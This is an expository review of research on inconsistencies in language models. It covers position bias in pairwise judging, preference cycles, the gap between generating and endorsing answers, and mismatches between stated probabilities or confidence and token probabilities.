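The order in which a model sees two options can change which one it chooses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models judged pairs of summaries of science news articles, with the lengths closely matched. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. The judges picked the same position both times, and so changed their verdict, on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

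In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first-placed summary in both orders 52 times as often as the second-placed one. When the article came last, it picked the second-placed summary in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first-placed one. Random noise would have produced both patterns about equally often. Letting the judge answer "Equal" and making it assess each criterion separately cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%.

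Judges also differ in how strongly they favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a similar test on a standard collection of news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 samples, choosing the second position both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 142 samples, choosing the second position both times in 68 and the first both times in 38. If a study shows each pair in only one order, a position effect could therefore look like a contradiction between the model's ranking and its scores.

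*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that many of these flips do little harm to an overall ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, the more likely result of a comparison is e^Δ times as probable as the other, where Δ is the gap between the two items' θ values. When Δ is 0.1, the ratio is 1.1, so either verdict fits the model almost equally well. When Δ is 3, the ratio is 20, so a verdict for the item with the lower θ is strong evidence of an error. The study tested this on school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. When the order of the two texts was swapped, the small Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But the rankings built from their choices correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

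Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of a model's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with its consistency on pairs that were far apart, but only 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. The same reasoning suggests that researchers should report discordance rates separately for close and distant pairs, because a high overall rate may just mean that the test contained many close pairs.

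Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs on which judges flipped were hardly more alike than the others, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868. This seems to conflict with the finding about close pairs, but summaries with similar wording can differ in quality. All of their pairs were also summaries of one article at nearly the same length, so there may have been few easy pairs for comparison.

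#### Cycles

When pairwise choices form a cycle, no set of scores can agree with all of them, so there must be at least one conflict with any scores that are not tied. The classic measure counts the cycles among all groups of three. If every one of n items meets every other once, and item i wins w(i) times, the number of cycles is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(i)(w(i) − 1)/2.

For four items with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, T is 4 − (3 + 1) = 0. With 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, T is 4 − 2 = 2, the maximum for four items. Dividing T by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 for the first set of choices and 0 for the second.

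In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used this coefficient on three small open models that decided which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. They also ran the procedure twice and used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings from the two runs. On all four datasets, Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles, but Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings between runs. A model that used a new random order for each run would have no cycles within a run, so the absence of cycles doesn't show that a ranking reflects a lasting belief.

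Full cycles are rare once researchers filter out unstable choices. Zarei and colleagues kept only groups of three summaries in which the judge picked the same winner for every pair in both orders. At most 1.7% of these groups formed a cycle, but in the worst cases only 117 to 161 of 800 groups passed the filter. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found a cycle rate of 0.0% for all its judges. Nearly all the violations of transitivity it found involved ties. For example, a judge might be unable to separate A from B or B from C, but prefer A to C. That pattern is reasonable if small differences add up to a noticeable one.

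Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied a stricter test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models the same pairwise questions many times and recorded how often each option won. If every option has one score and the only other influence on the choice is independent noise, then when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70%, and A beats C 75%. These preferences contain no cycle, but they fail the test because A should have beaten C at least 80% of the time.

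The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. The failures went beyond matters of taste, since two of the tasks had factual answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several orderings, each consistent on its own. If a model uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Allowing for several orderings often predicted the models' choices better than a single Bradley-Terry scale did. On city populations, the best fit for OLMo 3 7B used nearly five orderings, although the method became less reliable at five. But one ordering was enough for both Gemma models on the same task, and their choices had also failed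 the stricter test, so multiple orderings can't be the whole explanation.

Asking a model to rank all the options in one list prevents cycles, but the rankings can still be inconsistent. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models rank the four options of 1,140 exam questions from best to worst, and then from worst to best. GPT-4o's second list was the exact reverse of its first only 44.6% of the time, and the other models' rates were 28–34%. Some contradictions between a ranking and a set of scores may therefore depend on whether the researcher asked for the best or the worst option first. The models also gave each option a numerical score. GPT-4o's top option was correct 83.7% of the time when it ranked the options and 82.7% when it scored them, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two orders matched.

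#### Repeated comparisons

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, and for 28% of tasks, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed. The study randomized the order of the responses, so these figures may include the effect of order as well as random variation between repeats. On average, a majority vote needed 11 comparisons to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

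The two judges also scored each response 50 times. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but the judges often picked a winner. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can produce a verdict even when the judge has little or no preference. In Landesberg's results, by contrast, GPT-5's choices between equally scored responses were mostly right. The two findings are compatible if only some ties hide a real difference. Without an answer key, a researcher can start to identify those ties by repeating the comparison in both orders. A choice that changes with the order or from run to run gives little reason to doubt the tied scores.

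### One scale for prices and choices

A model's choices and scores may agree on order but not on the size of the differences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with money, which gives both kinds of answer the same unit. A model read a description of what someone wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In some prompts, it stated the most that the person would pay for a single item. In others, it saw two items with listed prices and stated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

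If each item x has one dollar value U(x), the answers must fit together. For item x at price p and item y at price q, the required change is

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $300 and up to $480 for another listed at $350. The second is the better deal by $30, so the model should also estimate that the second flight's price could rise by $30 before the two deals were equal. If it instead estimates that the price must fall by $20 to make them equal, its two answers favour different flights.

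Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and repeated each of 300 questions 15 times to compare averages. They looked for the dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers in each of nine groups of questions. They put no restriction on how the values depended on features such as travel time, so a poor fit could not come from a wrong formula for combining features. For five models, no single set of values fitted the answers in any group. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true in four groups. The typical remaining error was 1.6–6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different structure.

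The averages from the two types of prompt differed by more than sampling noise in 41.7–87.5% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. They favoured opposite items in 2.1–12.5% (one to six comparisons), counting only cases where both averages were clearly different from zero. These rates are lower than the conflict rates in *TrustJudge*, which come from different tasks and include ties.

Ford and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.5, the two types of prompt gave clearly different amounts in 40 of the 48 comparisons but clearly opposite preferences in only one. A test of order alone can therefore miss many differences. They had no human answers to the same questions, so their results don't show whether people would be more consistent, or which type of prompt comes closer to what a person wants.

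## How likely a model is to say an answer, against whether it endorses it

Researchers can measure how likely a model is to produce an answer, then ask it whether that answer is right. The model may reject an answer it would readily give, or accept one it would almost never give, a mismatch called the generator-validator gap. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap over whole sets of candidate answers and trains models to reduce it. Each candidate gets two scores, computed from the token probabilities of the answer itself and of the word "Yes". Each score ranks the candidates, and the two rankings can contradict each other, though the model itself states neither a ranking nor a probability.

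The generator prompt stops where the answer should come, as in "A poodle is a kind of". If p(A) is the probability of the answer's first token, the generator score is its log-odds:

generator score = log( p(A) / (1 − p(A)) ).

The validator prompt includes the answer, as in "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" Its score compares the total probability of the "Yes" tokens with that of the "No" tokens, counting variants in spacing and capitals:

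validator score = log( p(Yes) / p(No) ).

If "mammal" has a probability of 0.01, the generator score is −4.6. If "Yes" has 0.9 and "No" has 0.1, the validator score is 2.2. The scores needn't be equal, because "mammal" competes with thousands of other tokens and "Yes" only with "No". Rodriguez and colleagues require only that the two scores rise and fall together across many questions and answers.

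Google's small Gemma-2-2B often failed this test. It preferred "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but that example ranked only 554th by generator score. "Fruit" was the most likely token after "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The generator score therefore ranks the olive answer above the poodle answer, while the validator score reverses that order, which is an ordinal contradiction.

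A simpler test is whether a model accepts the answers it gives, but a model can pass by saying "Yes" to everything. One earlier training method raised Gemma's acceptance of its own answers on a word-substitution task from 41.5% to 93.4%. But across all the candidate answers, the correlation between Gemma's scores for saying an answer and for endorsing it fell slightly, from 0.584 to 0.550.

### How closely the two scores agree

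*RankAlign* covers four tasks: naming the category a thing belongs to (its hypernym), finding a substitute for a word in a sentence, predicting the last word of a passage, and answering trivia questions. The last two tasks included only correct answers. The models were Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, plus an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model on two of the tasks. The table gives Gemma's correlations before and after the new training.

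| Task | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | 0.764 → 0.942 | 0.548 → 0.875 | 0.451 → 0.890 |
| Word substitution | 0.584 → 0.766 | 0.328 → 0.676 | 0.365 → 0.604 |
| Last word | – | 0.061 → 0.600 | – |
| Trivia | – | 0.194 → 0.568 | – |

The correlations are much lower among the right answers alone because, over all answers, two accurate scores correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose half the candidates are right, and both scores are three standard deviations higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. If the scores are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is 0 within each group but 0.69 over the whole set. The correlation over all answers therefore partly measures accuracy, so the correlation among right answers is a better measure of whether the scores agree on finer differences.

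These correlations can be roughly converted to discordance rates. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.548 would mean that the two scores put about 32% of pairs in opposite orders. The last-word task's correlation of 0.061 would give a rate of about 48%, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scores.

### Training the scores to agree

The main version of the training makes the validator follow the generator's order. It first computes the generator's log-probability for every example, then draws two examples at random. It keeps them only if their log-probabilities differ by at least 2.5, which makes one answer at least twelve times as probable as the other. Call the more probable answer w and the other l, and let P be the probability that the model says "Yes" to each. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

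loss = −log σ( β [log P(w) − log P(l)] ),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) and β controls the sensitivity to the gap. When β is 1, this simplifies to −log( P(w) / (P(w) + P(l)) ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the probability of "Yes" as the strength.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 when asked whether olives are fruit and 0.8 when asked whether poodles are mammals. The generator ranks the olive answer higher, so the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. Swapping the two probabilities would reduce the loss to 0.22, and so would keeping the olive probability at 0.2 and cutting the poodle probability to 0.05. The formula doesn't depend on which statements are true, so a model can reduce the loss by rejecting a true one.

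On the trivia questions, training similarly left the models saying "No" to almost every right answer, even though their scores agreed much better on order. The share of right answers endorsed fell from 100% to 5.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 64.3% to 0.0% for its instruction-tuned version, while the correlations between their scores rose from 0.130 to 0.700 and from 0.193 to 0.654. Their ability to produce the right answers barely changed. The models probably shifted toward "No" because the loss rewards wide gaps between log-probabilities, and a log-probability can't rise above zero. A model can therefore spread its answers out only by making "Yes" less likely for most of them.

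On word substitution, the training made the generator worse. It used only the validator's questions, but the same weights handle both prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues counted an answer as accepted by the generator if its first token was among the 100 most likely. By this measure, Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give. The average of 1/rank for the right answers fell from 0.179 to 0.0002, so the model had almost stopped producing them. Adding a term that penalizes large changes from the original model prevented most of a similar loss on trivia, but not on word substitution.

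Higher agreement didn't reliably make the validator more accurate either. Gemma's validator became slightly worse at separating right hypernyms from wrong ones (its AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.935), while Llama-3.2-3B's improved on word substitution, from 0.816 to 0.897. Training the generator to follow the validator instead produced less agreement on hypernyms (0.871) but improved the generator, whose average 1/rank for right answers rose from 0.194 to 0.431.

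There is some evidence that the training does more than match two particular outputs. Training Gemma on hypernyms raised its correlation on trivia by 0.197. The gains also extended to new wordings, including "Deep down in your bones, do you believe that…", where the correlation rose from 0.536 to 0.766. But a general habit of saying "Yes" to likely phrases would carry over too, without giving the model truer beliefs. Once a model has learned to match its endorsements to its word probabilities, their agreement is also weaker evidence that either is right, because errors in the probabilities can spread to the endorsements.

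### What else affects the probability of an answer

The two scores may differ even when the model has one coherent belief. In a follow-up, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the raw scores should not be expected to match. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be right answers to the same question, but people use the first far more often. Similarly, a model asked to name a noble gas will rarely choose oganesson, though it is as correct as helium. A good validator should accept every right answer to a question, while a good generator has to divide its probability among them.

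They derive a correction by imagining an agent that only gives answers it believes are right. Let b be the agent's probability that an answer is right, and let s be how often it gives that answer, on average, when it believes the answer is right. Then

probability of saying the answer = b × s.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure of both helium and xenon, but s is 0.40 for helium and 0.05 for xenon. It says helium with probability 0.36 and xenon with probability 0.045, so it is eight times as likely to say helium even though it is equally sure of both.

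Now suppose someone asks the agent for a wrong answer. It gives a particular answer with probability (1 − b) × s′, where s′ is how often it gives that answer when it believes the answer is wrong. Dividing the first probability by the second and rearranging gives

b / (1 − b) = (probability when asked for a right answer / probability when asked for a wrong one) × (s′ / s).

If a familiar answer comes up equally easily in both cases, s′ / s is 1. The agent then gives helium as a wrong answer with probability 0.04 and xenon with probability 0.005. Both ratios are 9, which matches the odds of 0.9 to 0.1. The corrected generator score is the logarithm of this ratio. The assumption is hard to check because nobody can observe s or s′ directly, but the order of the answers would still be right if s′ / s were any constant.

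Rodriguez and colleagues tested this correction and one that needs less compute, which subtracts the log-probability of the answer's text without the question. The table shows the correlation between generator and validator in models with no extra training. The coding results are for Gemma-4-31B and the others are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Generator score | Following writing instructions | Python coding | Naming members of a category |
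|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.163 | 0.341 | 0.315 |
| Corrected with a request for a wrong answer | 0.253 | 0.385 | 0.480 |
| Corrected with the text alone | 0.440 | 0.224 | 0.500 |

Five of the six corrections raised the correlation without changing the model, so part of the original gap came from something other than disagreement about which answers are right. On coding, the correction that needs less computation did not raise the correlation, but it still made the generator better at separating working programs from faulty ones.

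Length can have a large effect too. One prompt asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The raw score adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so it favours short texts, and some short emails with too few placeholders scored highly. Across the candidate emails, the score's correlation with the validator was −0.24 before the correction that needs less compute and 0.64 after it. *RankAlign* avoids this problem by scoring only the first token, but then "heart attack" and "heart failure" would get the same score.

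Subject matter also affects probability. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) compared the probabilities of grammatical sentences with those of their ungrammatical counterparts. The probabilities within pairs were strongly correlated, but less so when the two sentences differed more in meaning. A grammatical sentence about an unusual subject can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one about a common subject.

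The equation for the imaginary agent also suggests a stricter test. Because s can't be greater than 1, the agent's probability of saying an answer can't be higher than the probability it gives to the answer being right. Competition from other answers can explain why a model rarely says something it endorses, but not why it often says something it doesn't endorse. The poodle example could easily be a case of competition, since "dog" is the more obvious way to finish the sentence. The olive example would break the rule only if the probability of "fruit" were higher than the probability of "Yes". It may not be, because a token can be the most likely of thousands without being very likely.

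When Rodriguez and colleagues used the correction in training, Gemma-4-31B's correlation on coding reached 0.763, compared with 0.409 with the original ranking loss. The validator became more accurate as well. But the new method also trains on answers labelled right or wrong, so these gains don't show that consistency alone improves a model's beliefs.

### Recognizing a fact without being able to produce it

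In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They measured the gap between producing an answer and recognizing it by accuracy instead of correlation. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it, and when they were later trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce it declined faster than their ability to recognize it. This gap doesn't have to be a contradiction, since people also recognize names they can't recall.

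After training on sentences that changed a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but said both the new and the old answers were correct. Nothing in the training sentences indicated that the old answer had become false. Differences in word frequency can't explain why the models endorsed both, because the questions supplied the answers and the models only had to accept or reject them.

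Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning didn't close the gap. They also asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a particular chart position in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

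### From 2023 to larger models

Linguists had already found that prompted judgments differ from direct probability measurements. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two in six models, the largest from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. To test grammar directly, a researcher can check whether "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also quote the phrase in a prompt and ask the model which word should come next. A model that did the prompted task perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

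Across four tasks, measuring a model's probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as prompting it. The results of the two methods also tended to correlate less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy suggested that the probabilities might show what a model knows about language, while its answers to prompts show how well it can use that knowledge. They concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

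This advantage in accuracy has not held up in larger models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that it generally shrank as models grew from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They suggest this is because a prompt also tests whether the model understands the question, which is harder for small models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and found that prompts were more accurate from 70 billion parameters upwards. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts generally did better on implied meanings too, though the best prompt varied by model.

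Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether unusual style makes direct measurement, which compares the probabilities a model gives to sentences, less accurate. The 17 models had to identify which word a sentence should stress. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Sentence probabilities were more accurate than guessing for every model, but the highest accuracy, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma-4-31B to choose between the two sentences. Pasternak then replaced the capitals and other standard markings with random symbols. This reduced accuracy more for sentence probabilities than for choices. Choices had been significantly more accurate in 5 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, and this rose to 12 with the random symbols.

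Pasternak suggests that sentence probabilities test something like production, while prompted choices test something like comprehension. If so, neither has to be the single correct measure of what the model knows.

The disagreement between the two measures persisted in larger models. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 means two methods agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. If both methods were right on 90% of sentence pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only 86.5%.

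They also tested whether a model's judgments are reports of its own probabilities. If so, the judgments should match that model's probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's. For the 294 sentence pairs where the models differed most, the correlation between judgments and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random starting point.

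## Stated probabilities against next-token probabilities

A model can state the right odds for a coin or a die and then continue a text about it as if the odds were different. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* with open models that were among the best in May 2024. They asked for the odds in a multiple-choice question, such as "What is the probability that the die falls on face 2?", and called the model's choice its stated answer. They also gave the model a text ending in "The die lands on face" and called the normalized token probabilities of the possible next numbers its revealed belief.

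They scored the stated answer by the model's probability of choosing the wrong odds. For the revealed belief, they used the largest error on any one outcome, known as the Chebyshev distance:

distance = max |q(i) − p(i)|,

where p(i) is the true probability of outcome i and q(i) is the model's normalized token probability for it. The table shows some of the results for Meta's Llama-3-70B.

| Event | Chance of choosing the wrong odds | Largest error in token probabilities |
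|---|---|---|
| Number of heads from three coins | 0% | 30 points |
| Four-sided die, after an unrelated roll of 1 | 1% | 21 points |
| Total of two four-sided dice | 100% | 7 points |
| Four-sided die, known to show an even number above 2 | 100% | 10 points |

Three fair coins give zero, one, two or three heads with probabilities of 12.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Llama-3-70B chose the right odds every time, but its token probability for at least one of these outcomes was off by 30 percentage points. In the last row, only a 4 is both even and above 2. The model gave "4" a token probability of 90%, but always chose the wrong odds when asked. The two columns use different scales, so they can't show which readout is better overall, but either one can be nearly right when the other is wrong.

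For a single die or a choice between equally likely options, the large models nearly always stated the right odds, but their token probabilities usually favoured the first possible outcome, such as face 1 or option A. The labels also affected the token probabilities. Llama-3-70B strongly preferred "Left" when it came before "Right", but did not prefer "Right" as strongly when the order was reversed. An earlier roll also shifted the token probabilities, even when the text said the rolls were independent. The token probabilities did better than the stated answers when the text gave partial information about the result. For example, if the text said that the roll was even, the odd faces got almost no probability.

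These mismatches between stated and next-token probabilities are mostly in size, not order. A model that states the same probability for every face of a die has not ranked the faces, so its next-token probabilities can't reverse their order.

### Newer models

The models in that experiment are more than two years old, but the mismatch also appears in later ones. Gu, De and colleagues (*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, 2026) told Google's Gemini models to pick one of four servers for a security check, with an equal chance for each, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. They repeated the request 1,024 times in separate conversations. Gemini 3 Flash picked its least favoured server only about 3% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who knew the pattern would succeed in 96.6% of attacks on the first model and 99.9%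 on the other two, compared with 75% if the choices were even.

These figures are shares of sampled answers, because token probabilities are hard to interpret in a model that reasons first. The reasoning may already contain the chosen number, which is then almost certain to come next. To measure the initial choice, Gu and colleagues switched off the reasoning in some open models and asked for a random digit from 0 to 9. OLMo3-7B-Think gave "3" a token probability of 69%. The base version, which lacks the later training in reasoning and following instructions, gave each digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%. That later training may have caused much of the bias. Mondal and colleagues had also found that base models' token probabilities were at least as accurate as those of the instruction-tuned versions.

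Models from more than one company have this problem. Zhao, Du and Wang (*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 standard distributions. With 1,000 separate requests for each distribution, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a survey from November, still describes models that correctly state a coin's bias but assign token probabilities that don't match it.

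### Why the two can differ without a false report

A next-token distribution describes which text is likely to come next, while a stated probability describes the event. The two can differ even if both are right. Suppose that half of all texts containing "the die lands on face" report real rolls, and the other half are stories in which the hero needs a six and gets it. The probability that the next word is "6" is then

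½ × ⅙ + ½ × 1 = 7/12,

or about 58%, and each of the other numbers has a probability of about 8%. A model with these token probabilities would be predicting the text perfectly. It would also be right to say that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on 6.

Chat models are also trained to give good answers, which can push their token probabilities towards the single best guess. If 70% of the marbles in a bag are red and the rest are blue, always guessing red is right 70% of the time, while guessing red 70% of the time and blue 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model could estimate the chance of red at 70%, state that figure when asked, and still give "red" a token probability near 100%.

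*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a text described someone drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a token probability of 99.7%. The true chance was about 50%, so GPT-4o ranked the colours correctly but gave red far too high a probability. A rule that always gave 70% to the more common colour came closer to the true odds than any of the 12 models tested.

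The best-guess account doesn't explain all of their results. GPT-4o-mini often favoured whichever colour the text mentioned first, even when it was the rarer one. The researchers had also told the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. The Gemini models had instructions to choose each server equally often, so neither the habits of writers nor the value of a good guess justifies their choices.

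Even then, the model may have the right odds but be unable to sample according to them. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models were good at recognizing which coin bias had produced a set of flips but bad at producing flips with a given bias. Gu and colleagues found that leading models could turn a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from the right distribution, so the models lacked a source of randomness rather than information about the distribution. A skewed token distribution is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated odds don't reflect its actual estimate.

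### Confidence in the model's own answers

Other studies compare a model's stated confidence in an answer with that answer's token probability. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice questions and took the normalized token probability of the chosen letter. A separate prompt showed the model the question, the options and its answer, and asked how certain it was on a six-step scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The prompt attributed the answer to "a language model" to discourage the model from favouring its own work.

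They compared the two measures with Spearman's coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. Without ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d(i)² / ( n(n² − 1) ),

where d(i) is the difference between the two ranks of answer i and n is the number of answers. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1. The table gives the range over five sets of questions.

| Model | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
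| GPT-4 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training and human feedback | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| GPT-3 with instruction training | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

GPT-4's average was 0.42. If both measures followed a normal distribution and had no ties, about 36% of pairs would be in opposite orders. But a six-step scale produces many ties, so the real share was probably lower.

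In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) told four models to answer factual questions and add "certain" or "uncertain", a cruder scale than a numerical probability. They then compared this word with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Spearman's ρ between the two ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, and Kendall's tau from 0.10 to 0.31.

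These coefficients can't reach 1, because one of the two measures has only two values. If a share p of the answers are "certain" and these are exactly the ones with the highest token probabilities, ρ is √(3p(1 − p)). Llama 2 output "uncertain" for 19% of questions in one dataset, so a perfect match would have given about 0.68. The actual coefficient was 0.24.

The correlation looked much stronger when Ni and colleagues sorted the answers by token probability, divided them into ten groups and compared the group averages. ρ was then between 0.75 and 0.95 in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Models tended to say "uncertain" more often as token probability fell, but the trend was too noisy to predict the word attached to any one answer. The correlation across groups also depended on the question. For one GPT-3.5 model, it was 0.12 when the model had to name a celebrity's parent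 and 0.92 when it was given the parent's name and had to name the celebrity.

Ni and colleagues concluded that token probabilities were a better guide than stated confidence to whether an answer was right. Their ChatGPT results support this better than their Llama 2 results. After they chose the best cut-off using labelled questions, Llama 2's token probabilities classified 72.5% of its answers correctly, compared with 45.1% for its stated confidence. But Llama 2 got only 29.6% of the questions right, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have scored 70.4%. The advantage came mostly from a cut-off that suited a model that was usually wrong. ChatGPT's token probabilities scored 67.4%, about ten points more than labelling all its answers "uncertain" would have.

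There is less evidence about newer reasoning models. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which even heavy prompt engineering failed to align how decisive models sound with their internal confidence. It also reports that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can change a model's internal confidence without changing how decisive it sounds.

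### How the prompt decides which measure looks better

In May 2026, Kim and Kang showed that comparisons like these depend on where the researcher reads the token probability. In one experiment, they kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, so only the token probability could change. They tested five models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings. The table gives the average AUROC of each measure.

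| Measure of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability in one comparison and worse in the other. The gap between the two measures changed by an average of 0.189, more than its average size after the bare question (0.145). For expected calibration error, the gap changed by 0.287, compared with an original size of 0.304. With each statistic, the better measure switched in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes too large for statistical uncertainty to explain. The gap also changed in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

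The wording of the instruction mattered most. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove stated confidence's advantage in AUROC over next-token probabilities. Wording had a much smaller effect on multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, where it never changed which measure had the higher AUROC.

Kumar and colleagues read token probabilities after a plain multiple-choice question, whereas Ni and colleagues read them after a prompt that also asked the model whether it was certain. This difference makes the correlations from 2024 hard to compare. Such differences may also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which measure is better calibrated.

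Stated confidence also has problems. In an experiment by Kim and Kang, it was affected more by the wording of a correct answer than by whether an answer was correct. They replaced the model's answer with others and asked for the probability that each was right. Writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised the stated probability by 0.114, while replacing a plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by 0.056.

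### How a model produces its stated confidence

Researchers have also looked for the source of stated confidence inside the network. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a long list of numbers that stores information. Each token can draw on the activations of earlier tokens but not later ones.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, from Google DeepMind, examines whether a model computes its confidence only when asked or has already done so by the end of its answer. Most of the experiments used the open model Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question and the model's answer, then a line break, then a request for a confidence rating. The activation at the line break can't depend on the request, which comes later.

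When the researchers pushed this activation towards its average value in high-confidence cases, the rating rose, and when they pushed it the other way, the rating fell. Replacing it with the activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, though the question and answer stayed the same. Scrambling the answer inside the network reduced the rating to the lowest level, and restoring only the line break's activation brought back part of the lost confidence. The same changes to the token after the line break had almost no effect.

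These experiments are good evidence that the model stores a confidence signal just after its answer and uses it later, but they don't show that this signal is the only source of the rating. With a short prompt, preventing the final token before the rating from reading the line break changed at most about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% in a control test. With a longer prompt, doing this made no difference, perhaps because the information reached the final token through the words in between. Most of the findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters.

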